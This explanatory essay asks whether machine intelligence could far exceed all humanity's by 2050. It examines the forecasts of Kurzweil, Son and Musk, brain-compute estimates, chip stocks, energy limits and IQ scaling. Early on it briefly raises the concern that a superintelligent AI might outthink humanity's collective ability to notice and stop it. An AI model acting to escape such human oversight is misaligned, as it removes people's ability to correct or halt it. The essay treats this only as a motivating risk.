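# Could measured machine intelligence far exceed that of all humanity by 2050?

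## What is predicted, by whom, and the three things it can mean

Several futurists and business leaders predict that artificial intelligence (AI) will exceed human intelligence by a particular factor on a particular date. The factors run from ten to a billion, and almost all the dates fall before 2050. Some compare AI with one person and others with everyone alive, and few say what unit they are using to measure intelligence. The best-known predictions come from the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, Masayoshi Son, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI.

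As of December 2026, AI is already ahead of people at some things. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in the field. Also in November, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeed about half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

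People who study catastrophic risk care how much further this goes because most plans for dealing with a dangerous AI assume that people, acting together, can notice what it is doing and stop it. That assumption holds for a machine that outthinks any one person, but may not hold for one that outthinks all of humanity's organised effort. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, expected machines "much more intelligent than us" and asked in May 2023, "How do we survive that?" (Taylor, 2023, *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish*).

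### Kurzweil: a billion times all human intelligence

The largest prediction is also the oldest. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, a set of questions and answers about his book *The Singularity Is Near*, gave 2045 as the date of the "Singularity", his word for a profound and disruptive change in human capability. He wrote that the machine intelligence created that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". "Today" meant 2005, when roughly six and a half billion people were alive.

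Kurzweil's unit was calculations per second. He put the functional equivalent of one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, noting that some estimates were a hundred times lower. His factor of a billion is a ratio of computing power, extrapolated to 2045, which he called "intelligence". The usual unit now is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations (such as adding or multiplying two numbers) that a computer performs per second.

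The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps the 2045 date but predicts greater intelligence in augmented people rather than in machines, as the 2005 book did. Kurzweil writes that people will merge with AI and gain "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". On the jacket, the publisher changed this to human intelligence enhanced "a millionfold" by 2045. Even if everyone alive were augmented and intelligence simply added up across people, the total would be a million times humanity's, which is a thousandth of the 2005 figure.

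His earlier forecasts have a mixed record. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in late 2011, which is close. He also expected the same power to cost about $1,000 by 2020. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and has sold for about $30,000. At that price, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, roughly 300 times less than he forecast. Consumer graphics cards gave better value, but not nearly enough to close the gap. There are also no effective models of the whole brain, which he thought it "conservative" to expect by the mid-2020s, and no table-top machines that build almost anything out of cheap raw materials, which he expected during the 2020s.

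Kurzweil's own figures don't fit well with his claim that the world has "kept on schedule". In 2005 he wrote that the price-performance of computing was doubling about every year, which would multiply it by about 260,000 over the 18 years to 2023. In his 2024 book he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is still a doubling roughly every 16 months, but the total is more than 20 times smaller than the 2005 rate implied. On the other hand, his forecast of human-level AI by the end of the 2020s now looks reasonable, though he recalls that many critics called his timeline overoptimistic at the time. He has a milder commercial interest than Son or Musk. He sells books about the forecast and works as a "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary" at Google, which builds some of the leading models.

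### Son: ten, a thousand and ten thousand times

Son has made more predictions of this kind than anyone, and they are inconsistent. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that surpasses people in almost all areas, and "artificial super intelligence" (ASI) to mean AI that far surpasses AGI.

- In February 2017, at a trade show in Barcelona, he predicted computers with an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. (IQ is a score on intelligence tests, scaled so that the average person gets 100.) Fortune (2017) gives that figure, and The Japan Times (2017) has him promising it of a single chip. A second article in Fortune, by Aaron Pressman, has an IQ 1,000 times the average human's, which would be 100,000. The lower figure has more reports behind it.
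- In October 2023 he told a SoftBank conference that AGI would arrive within 10 years and be ten times as intelligent as the sum of all human intelligence, with ASI following in 20 years at a factor of 10,000, according to the Reuters report on CNN (2023). The Associated Press, whose story Quartz carried, quotes him to the same effect about AGI. Taylor has him promising it by 2030.
- In June 2024 he told shareholders that AI would be one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035, as AI News (2024) reported. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, took the comparison to be with the most intelligent person on the planet.
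- In December 2025 he repeated the 10,000 to South Korea's president, according to RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025).
- In June 2026 he told the broadcaster CNBC that his ten-year estimate had been deliberately cautious, as Quartz (2026) reported, and that superintelligence was now two years away. A Chinese-language account by 陳, in *「超級智慧」即將到來！*, adds what he expected within those two years: AI ahead of people in 70 to 80% of fields of knowledge, and perhaps ten times as capable as the average person in those fields. Later that month he was back at 10,000 times before his shareholders, according to DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* (2026).

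The standard of comparison changes as much as the number does. In 2023 Son predicted that AGI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity. Nine months later, in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) wrote that AGI would only match a human genius. He kept the multiple of 10,000 for ASI but now measured it against "humans". If intelligence could be added up over eight billion average people, the 2023 AGI would equal 80 billion of them and the 2024 ASI would equal 10,000. The 2023 AGI, the lesser of his two machines, would then be eight million times as intelligent as the 2024 ASI. In October 2024, however, his own group, SoftBank (2024), again described AGI as "10 times the intelligence of humanity".

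Son comes closest to defining a measure of intelligence when he compares people with goldfish. RTHK quotes him as saying that the human brain and the goldfish's differ by a factor of 10,000, and that people will be in the goldfish's position relative to AI. Kita City (2024), a ward of Tokyo, summarizes the 2023 talk in Japanese and reports that Son divides the strength of an intelligence into hardware, meaning the number of neurons, and software, meaning learning. Neuron counts would roughly explain the 10,000, since a human brain has about 86 billion and a small fish something like ten million, but the factor would then measure only hardware. In the same talk, Son illustrated the difference by saying that a goldfish cannot grasp the word "abc", but no factor follows from that. When an interviewer asked him directly about the 10,000 in October 2026, he said that AI would without doubt become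 a thousand times smarter, "however you define it", according to the Chinese transcript in 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*.

His commercial interest is large and he is open about it. He said in Barcelona that he had spent $32 billion on the chip designer Arm because of the coming machine intelligence. By October 2026 he had put nearly $65 billion of SoftBank's money into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son has rare cautionary note on AI safety*. The same article reports his warning that superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous". In his letter to shareholders, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) says he wants to raise the group's net assets from ¥74 trillion to ¥1 quadrillion by 2042, but he gives no multiple for superintelligence.

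Reuters judged in the CNN story that his forecasts about the mobile internet had largely come true, but that those about the "Internet of Things", chips in everyday objects, had not. As an investor he backed Alibaba early and lost heavily on the office company WeWork. This record is little help in judging the factor of 10,000, which no event so far could have confirmed or refuted.

### Musk: smarter than everyone combined by 2030 or 2031

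Musk predicts when AI will exceed humanity's combined intelligence, but not by how much. In January 2026 he said on a podcast that he was confident AI would "exceed the intelligence of all humans combined" by 2030, Fortune reported. On 22 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that probably by 2030 or 2031 "AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively", according to PPC Land. Later that year he wrote on X that AI "probably exceeds the sum of all human intelligence in 4 or 5 years", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*.

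The only quantity he offered, on the podcast, was "intelligence density per gigabyte", meaning how much ability a model has for its file size. He thought current models fell short of what was possible by a factor of 100, and he expected AI to improve tenfold each year for the foreseeable future. Even if he is right, he gave no figure for humanity in the same unit, so we can't use his growth rate to calculate when AI would overtake humanity.

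His earlier dates have slipped. In 2023, Taylor reported, he warned that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025. At Davos, according to The Sociable, he made the weaker prediction that AI would be "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He named no test, so with under a month of 2026 left, people can argue either way about whether he was right. In reply, Fortune cites Bill Gates, who doubts that any expert can know whether AI will replace workers in one year or in ten.

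Musk has a financial interest in his forecasts because his companies sell the technology he is forecasting. xAI competes with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and in the same podcast he predicted that by 2030 there would be more Tesla Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are human surgeons. *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes him promoting his companies on stage at Davos. This interest does not make a forecast false, but it is a reason to ask what measurements support it.

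### Computing power, test scores, and humanity acting together

Under Reading A, the claim is that AI hardware will have more raw computing power than all human brains combined. Both "more" and "a billion times more" have a clear meaning here, because FLOP/s have a true zero and add up across machines. But a brain's FLOP/s have to be estimated, and the hundredfold range of estimates that Kurzweil himself mentioned makes any multiple equally uncertain. More important, a system can use a lot of computing power without being intelligent, as a warehouse of chips running weather forecasts does.

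In Reading B, the prediction is that an AI will score higher on a test than every living person. AI researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Exceeding people here means outscoring the best people available on the same benchmark. Exceeding them by a large multiple is harder to define. If the best person gets 95 questions out of 100 right, no machine can score more than about 1.05 times as much. Other scoring rules have no ceiling, but twice the points need not mean twice the ability. An IQ of 10,000, for example, need not mean 100 times the ability of someone with an IQ of 100.

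Reading C is that AI will be able to achieve more than humanity working together. The standard is the best that humanity, or a large organised part of it, can do on a task. No single person could design and build an airliner, but Boeing does it routinely, so a machine could beat every individual alive on every exam and still fall short of C. An AI might exceed the standard by being faster, more numerous or better at thinking, which are the routes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes. Saying that it exceeds humanity by a large multiple requires a further unit, such as time or cost. An AI that did in a week what would take a whole research field ten years would be about 500 times faster on that job, but the factor may be different for the next job.

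Speakers rarely stay within one reading. In his 2017 speech, as Total Telecom (2017) reported it, Son began with hardware. He said that by 2018 a processor would have more transistors than the brain has neurons, which he put at 30 billion, and that in 30 years it would have 30 times more. He called this "the birth of super intelligence". He then moved from A to B, saying that the average person has an IQ of 100 and that in 30 years computers would have one of 10,000, "beyond average people's comprehension". Nothing in the article explains how 30 times the transistors would produce 100 times the IQ. The hardware milestone arrived a little late, and the H100 has about 80 billion transistors, but no one could infer from that what the chip would score on an intelligence test.

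Musk's wording also shifts between meanings, though less visibly. "The sum of all human intelligence" suggests adding people up one by one, as A does with brains, while "all of humanity collectively" suggests people working together, which is C. One reader of his post on X, whom MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes, objected that the sum of all mammal intelligence may exceed the sum of all human intelligence today, and that this would be "possibly true but meaningless". The objection counts against using a sum, because mammals do not pool their abilities to build anything, so a large total would not show that they could do what humanity does. It does not apply to C, which is the version that bears on whether people could still stop a dangerous machine.

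## Computing power compared with eight billion brains

Adding up the computing power of all human brains gives Reading A a definite threshold for AI hardware to reach, though it may be a poor measure of what humanity can do. Kurzweil calculated such a threshold in 2005. His method is easy to follow, and we can now check it against two decades of data.

### How Kurzweil got to a billion

He multiplied 10^16 calculations per second per brain by ten billion people, a rounded-up world population, and got 10^26 for humanity. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs the rest of the argument from his book:

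- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second.
- The world spent about $100 billion a year on computing in 2005, and by 2030 it will spend $1 trillion.
- A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000. One year's spending in the early 2030s will therefore buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all human brains perform.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 on its own. One year's spending will then buy 10^35, a billion times humanity's total.

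AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil compares a year's production of hardware with the whole stock of living brains, when he should compare stock with stock. The difference matters little while growth is fast. If production grows by a factor g each year and nothing wears out, the total stock is g/(g − 1) times the latest year's production. When production quadruples every year, the stock is 1.33 times the latest year's production, which makes the date about two and a half months earlier.

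The other objection, that the choice of a billion is arbitrary, is harder to answer. By Kurzweil's own figures, each year from the early 2030s the world would produce as much computing power as all human brains combined, and he thought this too small a change to count as the Singularity. AI Impacts can't see why that much computing would leave society largely unchanged while a billion times as much would transform it. It suggests that a billion is at most an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened.

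The weakest step in Kurzweil's forecast is the price of computing. He expected progress to speed up enough for computing per dollar to rise a billionfold in about 14 years, between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which means more than quadrupling every year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts the actual improvement at about 1.5 times a year over six decades. At that rate, the 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s that $1,000 bought in 2022 would become about 4 × 10^17 in 2045. Kurzweil's forecast requires more than 200 million times as much.

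His forecast of spending was much more accurate. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, capital spending on AI alone will approach $1 trillion in 2026. The spending he predicted has therefore arrived early, although computing has not become as cheap as he expected. If we keep his method and his trillion dollars but use the observed price trend, a year's production of computing power in 2045 comes to about 4 × 10^26, or four times his figure for humanity.

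### How many operations a brain performs

The computing power of human brains is even less certain. The fullest attempt to estimate it is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software.

His main method counts signals between neurons. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another, and a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals crossing synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

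Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is to scale up from a part of the nervous system that engineers can imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in the 1990s that a computer could match the retina's detection of edges and motion with about 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's processing tissue, which suggests around 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain does no more computing per gram than the retina.

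Any computer that erases information must give off a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match a brain, and he gave less than a 10% chance that matching one takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

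The figure of 1 to 100 operations per signal is the easiest to dispute. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London needed artificial networks five to eight layers deep to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex. Carlsmith had already looked at an early version of this work, and if every neuron needed a network of that size, the estimate for the whole brain would be around 10^21 FLOP/s.

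I don't think the result moves the central estimate that far, though.

A network trained to copy a simulation can be far larger than it needs to be, and much of what it copies may play no part in thinking. The same researchers found that a network with a single hidden layer was enough once they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron. So 10^15 remains a reasonable central figure, though the true number could be a hundred times lower or higher, with some chance that it is higher still.

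### The world's stock of AI chips

Hardware is easier to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the five largest designers have delivered. It converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Most chips, including the H100, run about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so multiplying the number of H100-equivalents by the H100's 16-bit rate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives a fair estimate of total 16-bit computing power.

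By the end of 2025, the chip designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s in total. Perhaps 16 million of these were running, since chips take months to install. All 20 million together provide 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that matches about 20 million brains, or a quarter of one per cent of humanity. All 8.2 billion brains amount to 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s, 410 times as much.

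The date of parity depends on how fast the stock of computing capacity grows. Epoch AI estimated that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the surge after ChatGPT appeared. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. It is already close to that rate. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that pace, the stock would be about 50 million H100-equivalents in December 2026.

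These are the years in which the chips sold would match 8.2 billion brains, starting from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025:

| FLOP/s per brain | Stock grows 3.3× a year | 2.5× a year | 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2027 | 2027 | 2029 |
| 10^15 (central) | 2031 | 2032 | 2040 |
| 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2032 | 2035 | 2046 |
| 10^17 | 2034 | 2037 | 2052 |

On the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, machines are months away from matching eight billion brains, because that would take only 82 million H100-equivalents. If each brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s to match, which Carlsmith thought unlikely, machines would not get there until 2047, even if their total computing power grew 2.5 times a year.

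Computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year if spending stopped rising and only the hardware improved, at the rate that Genewein and colleagues report. The table puts parity slightly too late in this case, because buyers probably added more computing power in 2026 than the entire stock at the start of the year. If they kept spending the same amount, central parity would come around 2038.

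Operations per second are also only one way to measure a chip. Li's headline figure of 4.6 times refers instead to how many requests the world's chips could serve at once when running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. The Russian technology site iXBT explains the measure in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request comes with a stored context of 262,000 tokens (fragments of words), so memory and the speed of moving data count as well as arithmetic. Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as its older H200 on this index, a much larger lead than it has in raw operations. In a test with a real model, however, the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated throughput. By this measure, hardware capacity is growing much faster than the table assumes, but no one knows how many such requests are equivalent to one brain, so the measure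 can't give a date for parity.

### Electricity

At 700 watts each, 8.2 billion H100s would draw 5.7 terawatts (trillion watts). Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. The world therefore uses an average of 3.2 terawatts of electricity, and the chips alone would need 1.8 times that. Cooling and other equipment would also need power. Less than half of the power in an AI data centre reaches the chips, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), so the total requirement would be above 11 terawatts.

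Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including all overheads, compared with about 1.9 kilowatts two years earlier. A fleet this efficient would need 9 terawatts to match the computing power of eight billion brains.

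How far the power requirement falls by the early 2030s depends on how fast chips improve. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives two conflicting rates for leading chips, 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. If the stock grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would reach central parity in mid-2032. If either rate of improvement continued until then, the requirement would fall to between 1 and 1.7 terawatts, still a third to a half of the electricity the world uses today.

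Forecasters expect far less than this. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Even if AI used all of that power, an average of 114 gigawatts, and efficiency improved by 40% a year, it would run about 560 million H100-equivalents, or 7% of what central parity requires. To reach 560 million from 20 million, the total would have to nearly double each year. If that pace then continued, parity would come around the end of 2034.

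The IEA may be too cautious. Ostrovsky calculates that if present trends continue, AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030. Power costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips have good reason to pay for new generation. But grid connections are so slow that developers are planning their own gas plants, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and many of those projects are still at an early stage. Data-centre operators also have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024.

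At 20 watts each, 8.2 billion human brains run on 164 gigawatts. On the central estimate of the brain's computing power, a brain performs 35 times as many operations per joule as an H100. On the lowest estimate, the H100 is more efficient, because it would match 100 brains while using only 7 watts for each brain matched.

### Chips and money

TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and on fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the memory shortage the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Chip designers have also gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones over the past decade, roughly doubling throughput with each halving, but Epoch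 AI sees little or no room to go lower.

So far these limits have not clearly slowed the growth of total computing power. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Shipments of Google's own chips, measured in computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

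Money looks like the tighter constraint. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending must grow about 1.9 times a year for the stock to grow 2.5 times a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would reach about $26 trillion in 2031, roughly a quarter of current annual world output. Epoch AI similarly concludes that once the leading AI companies use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power each year only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

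A handful of companies do most of this spending. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent $230 billion on capital expenditures, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). All of them except Microsoft now spend more than their operations bring in, so they depend on outside capital.

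Investors became more nervous about providing that capital in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money but don't cancel orders. Understanding AI points out that AI revenue has more than kept pace with investment, and that analysts expect the five companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027.

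Growth will therefore probably fall below 2.5 times a year before the stock reaches central parity, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. But growth would have to fall a long way to delay parity past 2050. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the stock would reach parity by 2050 with average growth of 29% a year.

### A thousand times, and a billion

Matching humanity's computing power is the weakest claim under Reading A. If the computing stock kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would reach a thousand times the central figure for humanity in 2040 and a billion times in 2055. At the older rate of 3.3 times a year, it would reach a billion times in 2048, close to Kurzweil's date. But limits on electricity rule out simply extending these growth rates.

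At the H100's efficiency, a thousandfold margin would need 5,700 terawatts for the chips alone, or 3% of the about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reaching Earth. A billionfold margin would need 33,000 times all that sunlight.

Chips will improve, but the present technology has a limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how energy-efficient CMOS, the kind of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's chips, could become. They added up the least energy a chip can spend on switching transistors, on charging the wires between them and on leakage. Their central estimate of the limit is about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. At Epoch AI's two rates of improvement, chips would reach that limit between about 2038 and 2043.

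The Landauer limit is far beyond that. At room temperature it is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. An operation that takes in two 16-bit numbers and returns one erases 16 bits, so it must use at least 4.6 × 10^-20 joules. An H100 uses about 15 million times as much.

The power that the chips would need, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and without cooling or other overheads, is:

| Margin over all human brains | H100 efficiency | CMOS limit | Landauer limit |
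|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 5.7 terawatts | 29 gigawatts | 0.4 megawatts |
| A thousand times | 5,700 terawatts | 29 terawatts | 380 megawatts |
| A billion times | 5.7 billion terawatts | 29 million terawatts | 380 terawatts |

At the CMOS limit, matching the computing power of eight billion brains would be easy, since it would take 29 gigawatts and AI already uses tens of gigawatts. A thousand times as much computing power would need nine times the world's present electricity, which is hard to imagine by 2050 without an economic transformation. That margin is much more plausible if matching a brain takes only 10^13 FLOP/s, because 290 gigawatts would then be enough.

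CMOS chips could not reach a billionfold margin on any of these brain estimates. On the central estimate, they would need 165 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so even perfectly efficient solar panels in orbit would have to cover 165 times the area of the Earth's disc. On the lowest estimate, they would still need 1.7 times that sunlight. Chips operating at the Landauer limit would need about 120 times the world's present electricity on the central estimate. The only known way to get below that limit is reversible computing, which avoids the heat released by erasing information. Kurzweil discussed it in 2005 as part of his case, but reversible processors remain experimental, and the forecast requires them to dominate the world's hardware within about two decades.

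### What parity in operations would show

Parity would mean hardware was no longer the obstacle. If software then used operations as efficiently as a brain does, the world's chips could run as many minds as there are people.

That much computing power could exist without the software needed to match human intelligence. The K computer passed Kurzweil's threshold for a single brain in 2011, and one H100 has matched the central estimate for a brain since 2022, but neither could do a person's job when first switched on. Kurzweil agrees that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected researchers to learn the software of intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain. AI Impacts notes that he shows this knowledge growing quickly but never calculates, in years, whether it would be ready when the hardware was.

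A machine also does not have to reach parity in computing power to outdo people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and computers use their resources so differently that the brain's consumption is a poor guide to what a machine would need. A pocket calculator beats everyone alive at long division with a tiny fraction of a brain's operations. Training a leading language model, by contrast, takes about 10^26 operations by Ostrovsky's figure, about a hundred times what a brain performs in its first thirty years on the central estimate. The resulting model knows far more than a thirty-year-old about most subjects but may fail at things any thirty-year-old can do.

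The world's chips also don't work together. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers used less than half of them at the end of 2025. Many of the others are used to select the posts, videos and advertisements people see. Even the largest single machine would be a small part of the total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts.

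## What an IQ score means and where the scale stops

Reading B compares test scores. The best known is IQ, which Son used when he predicted a computer with an IQ of 10,000. A test score has one advantage over a count of operations, because a system has to do something well to earn it. But psychologists calculate IQ by comparing people with one another, which limits how high a score can go.

### How test publishers calculate an IQ

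The calculation starts from a raw score, the number of points someone gets on a set of questions. Forty points mean little by themselves, because the questions may be easy or hard. The publisher therefore gives the test to a norm group, a sample meant to represent the whole population, and works out what share of the group scores below each number of points. As Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019) explain in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, the publisher then finds the point on a bell curve that has the same share of people below it. Distances along the curve are in standard deviations, a measure of spread, and about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. The last step sets the average at 100 and makes each standard deviation worth 15 points:

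IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the share of people who score lower, and Φ⁻¹ turns that share into a number of standard deviations. Someone who outscores 97.7% of people is two standard deviations above average, so their IQ is 130. Test publishers compare people within age groups, since a bright six-year-old answers fewer questions correctly than an average adult.

The basic method uses only the order of the raw scores. Suppose the best person in a norm group of 1,000 gets 45 out of 50 questions right and the runner-up gets 44. If the best person had got all 50 right, the ranks would be the same, and so would everyone's IQ. An IQ is therefore a person's position among other people, which *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores* (Voncken, Albers and Timmerman, 2018) calls "relative standing".

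Statisticians call a scale ordinal if it gives only an order, interval if differences on it are also meaningful, and ratio if it also has a true zero, so that "ten times as much" makes sense. IQ is an ordinal scale. It is also an interval scale if ability follows a bell curve, which the method assumes but doesn't test. It is not a ratio scale, because an IQ of zero would mean a score 6.7 standard deviations below average, not an absence of intelligence. Ratios between IQ scores also depend on the average and standard deviation the publisher chooses. If the publisher had set these at 500 and 100, someone with an IQ of 145 would score 800, which is 1.6 times the average instead of 1.45 times. Son's computer, with the same ability, would score 66,500, or 133 times the average instead of 100 times.

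IQ used to be a ratio. Psychologists divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100 (Dolan, 2026, *What is the highest IQ ever recorded?*). The columnist Marilyn vos Savant took such a test at ten and scored 228 because she performed like someone aged 22 years and 10 months. By this definition, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would perform like an average person aged 1,000. Psychologists abandoned the method because mental age does not keep rising through adult life.

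### Where the scale runs out

If one person is ahead of all 8.2 billion people alive, the formula gives that person an IQ of about 195. Higher numbers describe larger populations than the world has:

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | One person in |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 32,000 |
| 180 | 5.3 | 20 million |
| 195 | 6.3 | 8 billion |
| 210 | 7.3 | 9 trillion |
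| 10,000 | 660 | about 10^94,593 |

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so no possible population could include one person with an IQ of 10,000.

IQ has no unit that is independent of ranking people, so we can't work out how much intelligence 660 standard deviations above average would represent. We can do the equivalent calculation for height, which is measured in centimetres. The standard deviation of men's heights is about 7 centimetres, so a man 660 standard deviations above average would be about 48 metres tall, whether or not any population includes such a man. On a scale built like IQ he would score 100 times the average, but he would be only 27 times as tall as the average man.

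Some real tests have scales that go past 195, but the highest scores in their data are far lower. Pearson normed the current adult Wechsler test on 2,020 people, according to its *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025). The best of 2,020 people has an IQ of about 149, so any higher score depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Pearson's extended norms for the children's version go up to 210, but Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) report in *Technical Report #6 Extended Norms* that only 16 of the 2,200 children in the norm group reached 150 on any composite score. The highest overall IQ among another 108 children, all highly gifted, was 162.

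Tests also run out of hard questions. A perfect score on Figure Weights, a set of puzzles about balancing scales, is 34. Under the extended norms, that earns the youngest six-year-olds 25 points towards their IQ, but children of nearly eleven and a half get only 21, because older children find the puzzles easier and there are no harder ones. Even primary-school children can get close to the 19-point maximum of the ordinary norms. In *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children*, a group of mathematically gifted children averaged 16.6 in arithmetic.

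Testing more people doesn't let a test measure ability beyond its hardest questions. *Reducing the Bias of Norm Scores in Non-Representative Samples* simulated 24 million people taking a 31-question test. If each question is worth one point, there are only 32 possible raw scores, and everyone of the same age who gets all 31 right has the same IQ. A machine that could also answer far harder questions would get that IQ too.

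### AI systems on IQ tests

The website Tracking AI gives language models Mensa Norway's 35 online picture puzzles, which Mensa International calls a practice test. Models that can't process images get the puzzles in words. The site's founder, Maxim Lott, aimed to describe each puzzle so precisely that a smart blind person could in theory draw it, according to *AIs ranked by IQ*. If a model refuses to answer, the site may ask again up to ten times, according to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026).

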